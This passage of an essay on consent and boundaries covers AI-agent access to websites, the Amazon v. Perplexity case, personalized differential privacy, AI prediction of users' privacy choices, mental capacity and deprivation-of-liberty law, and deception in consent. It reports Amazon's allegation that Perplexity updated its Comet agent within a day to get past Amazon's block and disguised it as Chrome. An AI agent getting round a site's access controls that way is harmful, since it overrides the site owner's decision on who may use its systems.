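Robots.txt was designed to keep programs away from pages, so it is a clumsy way to say that a search engine may index an article but an AI company may not train on it. The IETF set up a working group in early 2025 to write a vocabulary for such preferences, which a site could put in robots.txt or send along with each page. The group missed its first deadline, August 2025, as members struggled to agree on the categories. Under its drafts, stating a preference does not by itself create a right or prohibition, so any legal force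 has to come from copyright, contract or some other law.

All these signals also depend on the actor identifying itself, because a site can't turn away a program that looks just like an ordinary customer's browser.

### The customer says yes and the shop says no

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Customers were happy with this, but Amazon clearly objected. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get round it within 24 hours. Amazon sent a formal demand in October, accusing Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome, and sued in November. Perplexity argued, according to Search Engine Journal, that a user's agent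 inherits the user's permissions.

Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which Facebook had told another company, Power Ventures, to stay out of its systems. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, when it kept entering them, even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied similar reasoning to Comet. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*) and barred it from doing so. The appeals court suspended her order about a week later.

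On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. Comet runs on the user's computer, and only the browser contacts Amazon's servers.
2. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and sending instructions isn't the same as entering.
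4. The assistant can't be the one who enters, because the law covers access by a person and the assistant is a tool.
5. So the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

This reasoning avoids the conflict between the customer's permission and Amazon's refusal. The court decided that the customer was the actor, so the anti-hacking claim no longer applied to Perplexity. Amazon's refusal may still bind the customer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on the same page that a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman thinks website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to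 claim more than they need.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (as summarized by MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Most recently, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a pop-up reminding customers that they had agreed to its conditions of use.

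The customer and Amazon each have a boundary here, and the customer can waive only her own. She may let Perplexity see her orders and address, but her permission doesn't settle what Perplexity may do on Amazon's servers. Nor can Amazon use its boundary to control everything she does on her screen. Amazon told reporters that Muse seems to capture and store customers' passwords, which Meta denies, and that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. If the password claim is true, it is a good reason to keep an agent out. The objection about personalised features is mostly a complaint about how customers choose to shop, and the own-standard rule gives Amazon no authority over that.

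### Choosing your own epsilon

In statistics, a person's standard can be an exact number. Publishing the average salary in an office of five people reveals something about each person's salary, and a colleague who knows the other four can calculate the fifth. Differential privacy limits what published results reveal by adding random noise to them. The privacy parameter epsilon (ε) limits how much difference one person's record can make. At ε = 0, the record makes no difference, and the results are useless. Including the record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 at ε = 1.

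Usually whoever holds the data picks one ε for everybody, which is a common standard. In *Conservative or Liberal? Personalized Differential Privacy* (2015), Zach Jorgensen, Ting Yu and Graham Cormode let each person choose. A method M for producing results must satisfy, for every person p and every set of results S,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e<sup>ε<sub>p</sub></sup> × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ],

where one of the datasets D and D′ includes p's record, the other leaves it out, and they are otherwise the same.

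One of their methods is to leave people out at random. The analyst picks a ceiling t and includes anyone whose ε is lower than t with probability

π = (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>t</sup> − 1).

Records whose owners chose an ε of at least t are always included in the sample, and each of the others is included with a probability π that depends on its owner's ε. The analyst then runs an ordinary differentially private method with ε = t on the sample. Suppose t is 1, and Mira chooses an ε of 0.1, Tom 0.5 and Joan 1. Mira's record has a 6 per cent chance of being included, Tom's has a 38 per cent chance, and Joan's is certain to be. If Mira's record is included, it can multiply the probability of a result by at most e<sup>t</sup>. Since it is included only with probability π, the overall factor is at most 1 + π(e<sup>t</sup> − 1), which equals e<sup>ε</sup> for the ε she chose.

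The own-standard rule works unusually well here. Mira's strict choice makes the result only slightly less accurate for everyone else, and nobody has to agree with her. With a single ε, the analyst would have to impose her 0.1 on the whole office or override her. The main drawback is that the sample overrepresents people who care less about privacy, which distorts the result if they also differ in whatever the analyst is measuring.

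The guarantee covers Mira's record but not her choice of ε, which can itself reveal something about her. Suppose 10 per cent of employees have a certain illness, and 60 per cent of them choose the strict setting, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Someone who sees that Mira chose it can then infer a 25 per cent chance that she has the illness. Her choice has tripled the odds, whereas at ε = 0.1 her record's effect on the published result could have shifted them by at most about 22 per cent. Choosing a more common setting would have protected her privacy better.

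An agent's choice of settings can reveal something about it. Hiding the settings from outsiders helps, although the analyst still sees them. Making the strict setting the default helps more, because keeping it then reveals very little. Browser signals have the same problem. In 2019 Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari because websites could use the setting to help tell visitors apart.

### Predicting the answer

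An AI assistant that books a trip may need a dozen pieces of personal data, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as booking the trip herself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict what each user would approve in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They had 205 people decide what data an imagined assistant could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their model learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of similar people.

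The model predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. With no history of the person, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8 per cent. When the model made only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but at least a quarter of the decisions went unpredicted.

Wrongly sharing data is usually worse than wrongly withholding it, so the rate of each kind of error matters more than overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8 per cent and a recall of 85.2 per cent. If these refer to permissions, as seems likely, users would have refused about 7 in 100 of the permissions the model granted, and the model blocked about 15 in 100 of the requests users would have allowed. The figures also imply that users allowed roughly 70 per cent of requests, so always predicting yes would have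 been slightly more accurate than the model was without any history.

With the costs used earlier, sharing data on a predicted yes costs about 7.2 on average. Holding back on a predicted no costs about 2.9, because some of those users would have agreed. Asking the user costs 1, so it is better than either. But if the cost of asking rises to 3 by the third question of the day and 8 by the eighth, the assistant should start relying on a predicted no at the third question and on a predicted yes at the eighth. A predicted yes could replace even the first question only if it were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

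A harder test gave worse results. For *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 14,850 judgements from 169 people about 60 situations in which someone passes on private information against the usual norms. Each situation came in nine versions, ranging from a vague remark about nobody in particular to a full account with names. People found 49.89 per cent of the versions acceptable, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. Given a person's judgements on six other situations, GPT-5.4 predicted that person's judgement correctly 72.45 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 71.98 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 59.7 per cent.

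Giving the twelve models a person's history raised their accuracy by at most 11.41 percentage points over giving them only the situation. The history often reduced one kind of error more than the other, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved evenly on both. A model could therefore become more accurate overall and still share more than its user wants.

A cruder method, giving the same answer for everyone, does surprisingly well on the easiest versions. About 74 per cent of people accepted the vaguest, most anonymous version and 29 per cent accepted the most detailed and identifiable one, so approving the first for everybody and refusing the second would be right 74 and 71 per cent of the time. Knowing the person presumably helps most with the versions in between. The study also assigned people to judge as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and only the last of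 these is the protected party.

The 29 per cent accepted a full, named disclosure of a kind that privacy norms forbid, so an assistant that always followed those norms would withhold things that many people are happy to share. But if it approved such disclosures for everyone, it would wrong the other 71 per cent.

Models are better at estimating what people think on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) compared how 13 models and 677 people rated the privacy of 250 texts, and found that the models approximated the overall human view well but were limited as judges of something so personal. A model can therefore help set a default, but it can't supply Mira's own standard. Asking her about her general attitude to privacy may not help either. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) notes a lack of evidence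 that the categories in Westin's privacy surveys reliably predict how people react to specific situations.

Even an accurate prediction isn't permission. A hairdresser who correctly guesses a sleeping customer's taste still doesn't have permission to cut their hair. The predictor may also be biased, because a company that profits when its assistant shares data has a reason to make it overestimate what users would agree to, and a user who never sees the questions is unlikely to notice. Predictions are safer when they are used to decide which questions to ask. The assistant can act alone where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, save its few questions for doubtful cases with high stakes, and keep a list of what it shared so that the user can correct it. Those corrections give the assistant feedback that relatives don't get when they have to guess what an unconscious patient would want.

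## What if the protected party lacks the capacity to decide?

Asking, posting a sign and predicting an answer all work only if the party is able to set a standard, and some people aren't. A patient in a coma can't answer, and a woman with dementia who asks every morning to go home may mean a house her parents sold sixty years ago. If each party sets its own threshold, someone has to decide which parties are able to do so and how to treat those that aren't.

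In England and Wales the test comes from the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The test for capacity applies to one decision at a time, so a woman with dementia may have the capacity to choose her lunch and refuse a flu jab but not to sell her flat. Assessors must presume that she has capacity and try every practicable way of helping her decide. They can't treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks capacity.

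A finding about capacity can determine whether doctors may operate on a patient who refuses. In 1993 a 68-year-old man at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, refused to have his gangrenous leg amputated below the knee. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had been a famous doctor, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 per cent. The High Court found that he understood and could weigh what the doctors had told him, and forbade them to amputate without his written consent. In 2015 a 73-year-old man, Mr B, also refused an amputation, although his infected foot would probably kill him within days. He told the judge that angels had promised him a place in heaven. The judge found that Mr B couldn't weigh the decision, but still refused to authorise the operation because it would override religious beliefs and a fierce independence central to who he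 was.

The first man's refusal settled the matter. Mr B's was only evidence, and another judge might have given it less weight.

"Weigh" is as vague as "intrudes on", and a doctor who thinks a refusal foolish may be quick to doubt that the patient weighed anything. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that riskier choices should require more ability. On their view, a patient might have the capacity to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it. That protects people from fatal mistakes, but it also gives the actor a way round the own-standard rule, because a surgeon who can't change his patient's threshold can still question whether she is able to set one.

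### Deciding for someone, or with them

The judge in Mr B's case was applying the Act's rule that anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and consult relatives and carers where practicable, but makes the final judgement alone. American courts more often use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen. The two approaches overlap in practice because English judges now try to see a patient's interests from the patient's point of view.

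Substituted judgment works best for someone who once had opinions on the matter. Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old with leukaemia, had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to discuss medical treatment. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a decision not to give him chemotherapy. It reasoned that he would have refused if he could have understood his situation, including that he would never know why people were making him feel so ill. The result may well have been humane, but the judges had no opinions of his to work from, so they were really deciding what was good for him.

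Under Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and states must give them the support they need to use it. A man who can't follow a tenancy agreement might still choose between two flats after visiting them with a friend who explains the rent in pictures. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to abolish substitute decision-making. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants after significant efforts, supporters should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, rather than on the person's best interests.

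Under the own-standard rule, supported decision-making helps the party set t<sub>p</sub>, substituted judgment estimates it, and best interests gives it some weight among other considerations. This makes the committee's order of preference attractive, but sometimes a person cannot decide even with support. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode refuses to eat because he thinks the food is poisoned. A supporter who concludes that he really wants to live, and should therefore eat, is no longer helping him decide. For such cases, Ireland's reformed law, in force since 2023, keeps a last tier in which a court appoints someone to make the decision. That seems more honest than calling every decision supported.

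### A gilded cage

A care home that locks its doors to keep a resident safe may be depriving her of her liberty, whoever chose the home for her. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from depriving anyone of liberty except on listed grounds and by a legal procedure. The European Court of Human Rights tests for this by looking for an objective element, confinement to a restricted space for a significant time, and a subjective element, the absence of valid consent.

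In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered three people with learning disabilities, one of whom, known as MIG, lived happily with a foster mother. The majority adopted what it called an acid test, under which a person is confined if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It assumed that people who lack the capacity to decide where they live can't validly consent to confinement, so MIG's happiness made no difference.

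This was an unusually strict use of a single standard for everyone, because nothing the resident felt could change the threshold. The majority had a practical reason, which was that someone independent had to check any arrangement that counted as a deprivation of liberty, and people who can't complain probably need that check most.

Councils soon had more checks than they could carry out. Applications to authorise confinement in English hospitals and care homes rose from about 14,000 in the year before the ruling to more than 330,000 in 2023–24, according to the National Health Service. Councils completed only about a fifth of the standard applications within the legal limit of 21 days.

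### The ruling of June 2026

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to confinement through their wishes and feelings, provided these went beyond acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the UK Supreme Court whether this would be incompatible with Article 5. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), which lawyers call AGNI, seven justices unanimously held on 2 June that it would not. They also overruled *Cheshire West*.

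The justices held that a person can give valid consent under Article 5 without legal capacity if they are conscious of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living arrangements, and show that they accept them. The woman with dementia may forget within a minute that she could live in her own flat with carers visiting four times a day, so she can't weigh that option against staying. But if she knows she lives in the care home, likes it there and could make it clear if she didn't, she may be able to consent to the confinement.

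Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that a resident of a secure care home can count as having tacitly consented if she understands her situation and doesn't object despite having a realistic opportunity to do so. If there is serious doubt about her attitude, nobody may infer consent.

The court also abandoned the acid test of confinement. Judges must now consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff impose them. They can also consider how normal the home is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person objects. No single factor is decisive, and in difficult cases judges compare the person's situation with being held in a prison cell.

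On this approach, neither sister had suffered a deprivation of liberty. MIG's case is easy. MEG lived in a small residential home run by the health service, took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. The justices thought she was happy enough there to have validly consented. They noted that the home didn't give her the tranquillisers to stop her forming a view, and that they didn't seem to have had that effect. Another observer could have seriously doubted that she consented, given her outbursts.

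If a resident's circumstances amount to confinement and she makes it clear that she doesn't accept it, a court will usually find a deprivation of liberty. The state can still keep her there if it follows the procedure and justifies the confinement, so objecting gets her only a review.

The court treated people who can't form any wish to leave as a separate group. It reasoned that someone in a minimally conscious state isn't deprived of liberty, because nobody is preventing them from doing anything. It also suggested that when a person can't express a view, the view of whoever has authority to decide for them might sometimes settle the subjective element. Belinda Schwehr, a specialist in social care law, welcomes the end of the acid test and the new account of consent, but objects to "replacing P's will with somebody else's" (quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *AGNI response*). Her objection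 is strong, because a guardian's satisfaction with a care home is weak evidence of how the resident feels.

To waive a Convention right, a person needs legal capacity and full information. The court avoided this requirement by making consent part of the definition of a deprivation of liberty, so a contented resident has not been deprived of liberty and has nothing to waive. The own-standard rule works the same way, since a contact below Joan's threshold doesn't count as an intrusion on her. But the resident still loses the same protection as if she had waived it, and she may understand far less than Joan does about what she is losing.

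### Consent that ends the checks

When a court or council finds that a resident consents, the resident loses the safeguards attached to deprivation of liberty, including independent assessment, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid. In a joint statement, *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'*, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society predicted that the vast majority of people with these protections would lose them. According to Sense's *Supreme Court ruling is "a major blow"*, around 90 per cent of the people the charity supports had these protections.

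The three charities also warned that the law might now treat passivity as consent, even in someone whom staff restrain or sedate. This partly overstates the ruling, because the court said that compliance may carry less weight when a person is taking sedatives that could suppress objections. But the charities have identified a real circularity. The independent visits were one way to find out whether a quiet resident was content or had given up. If the home's staff report that she is happy, and their report ends the visits, nobody from outside may ever check it, and the actor then controls the evidence about the protected party's standard.

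According to Clyde & Co's *Rethinking "Liberty"* (2026), the court answered that other protections remain, including other Convention rights, at least yearly reviews of restrictions, and councils' duties to safeguard vulnerable adults. The justices didn't think a wish for more safeguards justified stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". That is persuasive as a point about interpreting a treaty, but it leaves open whether the remaining protections are good enough, which is what worries the charities.

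There are also good arguments for the ruling. The court thought it arbitrary to disregard what every resident without capacity says about her home because some residents can't say anything. The old process could itself be intrusive. Open Justice Court of Protection's *AGNI* (2026) reports that people whose relatives were safe and happy found it "nonsensical and often intrusive", though it also raises concerns about residents of institutions where abuse goes on behind closed doors. And if British judges read Article 5 too broadly, a public authority can't ask Strasbourg to correct them. *Downward Self-Correction* (Buziuk, 2026) reports that the court concluded it had a particular responsibility to keep British law in line with Strasbourg's.

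Suppose 900 of 1,000 residents are content and 100 are unhappy. Assessors correctly identify 95 per cent of the contented residents, but also mistake 20 of the unhappy ones for content. Under the acid test, all 1,000 get a full review. Under the new test only 125 do, including 80 of the unhappy ones. That is 875 fewer reviews, and assessors miss only 20 unhappy residents, but those 20 are the ones who have stopped complaining, and some of them may live in the worst homes.

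A lighter check on every resident would help, such as a short yearly visit by someone who doesn't work for the home. The visit would happen whatever the resident thought of it, but how much further the inquiry went could depend on the resident's own view.

### Reading people who say little

The government's first guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), came out on 15 June. It tells assessors that compliance isn't automatically consent and to ask how they know what the person understands and wants. They should watch for behaviour that can be an objection, such as trying to leave or pushing staff away, allow for sedation and fear of consequences, and visit more than once if necessary. The guidance predicts significantly fewer authorisations in the long term but asks staff to refer doubtful cases in the meantime.

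Judges have since begun to apply the ruling, and their cases show how hard it can be to read someone's attitude. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists the restrictions on AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability. They include one-to-one support day and night, locked outside doors, a locked garden gate and window restrictors. The judge held that AR's circumstances did not amount to confinement, partly because he would need close supervision and limits on his movements wherever he lived. But the judge was uneasy about the comparison with a prison cell, warning that it could make highly restrictive homes look harmless because they have no bars on the windows, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports. The case is going to the Court of Appeal by an accelerated route, according to Mental Capacity Law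 and Policy (2026).

The case of TW, a woman in a care home in Worcestershire, supports the charities' worry. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to meet her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. A social worker's evidence gave a different picture. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that TW had repeatedly objected to living there, though mostly to people from outside the home rather than to her daily care staff. Anyone who relied on the staff's impression could easily have missed her objections.

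In November 2026 a judge considered the case of AB, a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability. Everyone involved agreed that a Caesarean was in AB's best interests. The judge observed that AB can express preferences, but usually by reacting to what is happening rather than by talking about it beforehand. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) quotes the judge declining to read AB's response to a doctor as a preference for the operation. The judge would say only that AB had not yet objected to something AB barely understood. This is a good model for applying the rule about serious doubt, because it records only what AB had communicated. The judge added that if the hospital were sedating AB because she strongly objected to a Caesarean, that might well be a deprivation of liberty.

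### The unconscious patient

A patient who arrives at hospital unconscious has no present attitude to treatment. By default, the emergency doctrine lets doctors treat such a patient, but only if the treatment can't wait and they have no reason to think the patient would refuse it. In a 1933 Canadian case, a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it because he believed it threatened the patient's life. The court sided with him. In a 1949 Canadian case, a doctor found fibroid tumours during a Caesarean and tied the woman's tubes to spare her a dangerous pregnancy later. She could have decided for herself after waking, and the court ruled against the doctor.

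*Malette v. Shulman* (1990) established that a patient can override the default in advance. Georgette Malette was badly hurt in a car crash in Ontario in 1979. A nurse found a card in her purse saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. She had signed it, but it was undated and unwitnessed. Dr David Shulman, who believed she would die without blood, gave her transfusions and continued after her daughter told him to stop. Malette recovered and sued him for battery, and the trial judge awarded her $20,000.

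Shulman argued that he couldn't know whether Malette had changed her mind since signing the card or had ever understood the risk. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award, holding that he had no evidence for either doubt and that speculation didn't entitle him to ignore her instructions. Otherwise no written refusal could bind a doctor, since an unconscious patient can't confirm that she still means it.

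The card worked much like a "no junk mail" sticker, but a mistake about it could be fatal. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by asking for more formality. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. Malette's card would have failed because nobody had witnessed it, although her refusal was perfectly sincere. Doctors would still have had to consider it in judging her best interests. (A directive that conflicts with what the patient now seems to want raises a separate problem.)

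### How well relatives guess

Most patients carry no card, so doctors turn to the family. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives or other chosen representatives could predict a patient's wishes. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Representatives the patients had picked did no better than those the law would assign, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not.

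The following year the same three researchers tested a crude rule that ignored the individual and predicted that people want treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the situations they compared, the rule and the relatives were each right about 78 per cent of the time. Neither 68 nor 78 per cent is a fixed measure of how well families know each other, because accuracy depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

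Better conversations may help. In a 2015 trial with dialysis patients, Mi-Kyung Song and colleagues found that a structured discussion with a trained nurse made patients and their representatives more likely to agree about the goals of care.

Patients also care about more than accuracy. Some would rather have a husband or daughter decide, even wrongly, than a stranger with better statistics. But when Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed how making these decisions affects relatives in 2011, they found that at least a third suffered stress, guilt or doubt, often for months and sometimes for years.

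### A model of one patient

In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want, then use characteristics such as age and sex to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that the predictor relies on bare statistics about other people. Even if 80 per cent of women of a patient's age would refuse a ventilator, that seems a poor reason to withhold one from her.

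Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They suggest adapting a large language model to an individual patient, using material such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what she would probably want. Earp and colleagues intend it to assist the people who decide, not to replace them. Because the evidence comes from the patient's own life, the proposal answers much of Sharadin's objection.

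The privacy experiments described earlier tested the same basic idea on smaller decisions, with some success. The models' accuracy in those experiments can't fairly be compared with the relatives' 68 per cent, because the questions were completely different. The people in those experiments had also just made several similar decisions, whereas few patients leave behind recent decisions about ventilators. A fair test would put the same medical questions to patients, their relatives and the model. Even that would measure only what people say while they are well enough to take part.

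Personal writing may also be misleading evidence. A man who tells friends, as a joke, to pull the plug if he ever supports another football club has not expressed a view on life support. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its prediction, which may persuade a tired family even if the patient never reasoned that way. Whoever controls the model or its data could also skew the prediction. A hospital short of beds would benefit from a model biased towards predicting that patients would refuse treatment, and a relative could choose which emails to hand over.

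Reading a patient's private correspondence to protect her autonomy is awkward in itself, so she should authorise it beforehand. A patient who can do that could also write a directive, but no directive covers every situation. She could write down the decisions she feels sure about and let the model help with the rest. She could also test the model while she is well and correct its mistakes.

The most basic objection is that a prediction isn't consent, as with the hairdresser and his sleeping customer. The objection is weaker here because a doctor treating a patient in a coma often can't wait for her to wake up, as the hairdresser could have, and the usual alternative to the model's guess is a relative's guess. But it still counts against treating the model's answer as the patient's own. If the model and the patient's daughter disagree, that is a reason to look for more evidence of what the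 patient wanted, perhaps from her family doctor or a friend who remembers what she said when her own mother was dying.

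## What if the protected party has been manipulated?

A hospital short of beds could skew a prediction of what an unconscious patient wants. If the patient is awake, the hospital could try to change what she wants. The own-standard rule compares an act's effect, m, with the party's threshold, t<sub>p</sub>, regardless of how the party came to have that threshold.

Suppose the neighbour will accept 25 minutes of trumpet and the trumpeter wants to play for 60. The trumpeter tells him, falsely, that he is dying and wants to play while he still can. The neighbour raises his threshold to 60, and the trumpeter plays for an hour. If b is the lie and a is the hour of playing, then

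m(b, p) ≤ t<sub>before</sub> < m(a, p) ≤ t<sub>after</sub>.

Neither act intrudes on the neighbour by the threshold he held at the time, although the hour would have by the threshold he held that morning. He might well count being lied to as an intrusion, but he doesn't know it happened. Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't count the lie either, because the lie reached him through his ears.

A commenter on the post *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* describes the same problem in terms of membranes. An agent maintains its membrane and decides what the membrane lets in, so manipulation "can result in configuring a membrane to admit harmful things". The post distinguishes violating a boundary, as a thief does to a house, from dissolving it, as an arsonist does. The trumpeter's lie fits neither description well, because the neighbour's boundary is intact and he still controls it,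 but the trumpeter has chosen its setting.

### Fraud and pressure

Under the Second Restatement of Torts, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023) quotes, consent doesn't cover an unexpected contact or harm if the person agreed because of a substantial mistake about the nature of the contact or how much harm to expect, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. Consent given under duress doesn't count either.

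Suppose a student pays Joan £20 to let him practise massage on her shoulders. If he hides from her that the oil contains a drug, she hasn't consented to the drug. If the oil is ordinary but the £20 note is forged, the traditional view is that her consent to the massage stands, because she knew what he was going to do to her shoulders. Lawyers call the first kind of deception fraud in the factum and the second fraud in the inducement. Fischer (1977), in *Fraudulently Induced Consent to Intentional Torts*, calls it a fallacy that fraud in the inducement leaves consent valid. Joan would probably agree, since she consented to the massage only in return for payment.

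If Joan wrongly assumes that the student is qualified, and he doesn't know she thinks so, her consent is still valid. This works like a notice requirement, because it holds actors responsible only for mistakes they knew about or caused.

Pressure doesn't always invalidate consent. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons imagines a host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation and hopes he will decline. If the guest comes, he isn't trespassing. Reluctant consent counts unless the reluctance comes from illegitimate pressure, so someone has to decide which pressure is illegitimate.

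The hardest cases involve neither a lie nor a threat. In *Norberg v. Wynrib* (1992), a Canadian doctor supplied painkillers to a patient addicted to them in return for sex. She knew what she was agreeing to, but the Supreme Court of Canada still held him liable. Three of the six judges reasoned that her consent was ineffective because the doctor had exploited the imbalance of power between him and his patient. According to UBC Wiki, the court also accepted that public policy can sometimes defeat consent.

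English law on gifts and contracts has a useful doctrine for such relationships, called undue influence. If a patient trusts her doctor and gives him her house, a court will presume that he influenced her improperly unless he can show that she decided freely. She doesn't have to prove what he said to her in private. Evidence that she took independent advice helps his case.

### Which lies cancel consent to sex?

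English criminal law gives a deceived person much less say. By statute, there is no consent to sex if the defendant lied about the nature or purpose of the act, or got agreement by impersonating someone the victim knew personally. For other lies, a court asks whether the victim agreed by choice and had the freedom and capacity to choose. Judges have held that a man may be guilty of rape if his partner consented on condition that he wear a condom and he secretly did not. But they upheld a decision not to prosecute an undercover policeman who had a relationship with an environmental activist while pretending to share her beliefs.

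In *R v Lawrance* (2020), a woman asked a man she had met online to confirm that he had had a vasectomy, because she didn't want to risk pregnancy. He said he had. The next morning he messaged her that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had a termination. A jury convicted him of rape, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the lie was not closely enough connected to the performance of intercourse, even though she would have refused had she known the truth (Krebs 2020, *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*).

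The trial judge had called this kind of distinction "artificial", with some justification. A woman who insists on a condom and a woman who relies on a vasectomy may both be trying to avoid pregnancy, but the law lets only the first woman's condition determine what she consented to.

Governments and courts are still deciding which deceptions make sex a crime. Denmark made it a separate offence in July 2025 to break a partner's condition that a condom be used, and B.T.'s *Første sag om kondomsnyd er på vej til retten* (2026) reports that the first case is on its way to court. In England, the campaign group Sex Matters challenged guidance telling prosecutors that deception about gender identity can invalidate consent. The High Court approved the guidance, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Sex Matters v DPP* (2026).

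### Dougherty's deal-breakers

The philosopher Tom Dougherty thinks there should be no such list, at least in ethics. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, calls a fact a deal-breaker if the person, all things considered, would be unwilling to have sex given that fact. He argues as follows:

1. Having sex with someone without her valid consent is seriously wrong.
2. Someone deceived about a deal-breaker has not validly consented.
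3. So deceiving someone into sex in this way is seriously wrong, whatever the lie was about.

He supports the first step by pointing out that sex with a comatose patient would be seriously wrong even if it did her no harm and she never found out. The lack of consent explains this wrong better than harm does.

The second step is more controversial. Dougherty imagines Victoria, a hippie who wants to sleep only with people who share her love of nature and peace. Chloe, who served in the army and likes animals mainly to eat or hunt, tells her that she was a humanitarian worker and loves animals. Most people would call this sleazy but not a serious wrong. Dougherty thinks they are assuming a view about which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that Victoria should decide this for herself. If she cares about her partner's career, then it bears on whether she consented.

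Dougherty compares Chloe with Aisha, who wants to bring her Chihuahua into a friend's flat. Aisha knows that the friend can't stand Chihuahuas, so she says the dog is a Great Dane, and the friend agrees. The friend has not agreed to let in the Chihuahua, and Aisha can't defend herself by saying that the friend agreed to a dog. His principle is that the rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive, and our intentions come with conditions, many of them unspoken.

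This is close to the own-standard rule, applied to facts instead of thresholds. Dougherty accepts that it has an awkward consequence. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that Stalin once owned them. If Courtney would have refused had she known, she has not validly consented. Dougherty replies that Candace is blameless because she had no way of knowing, and that we would judge her differently if she had known and kept quiet.

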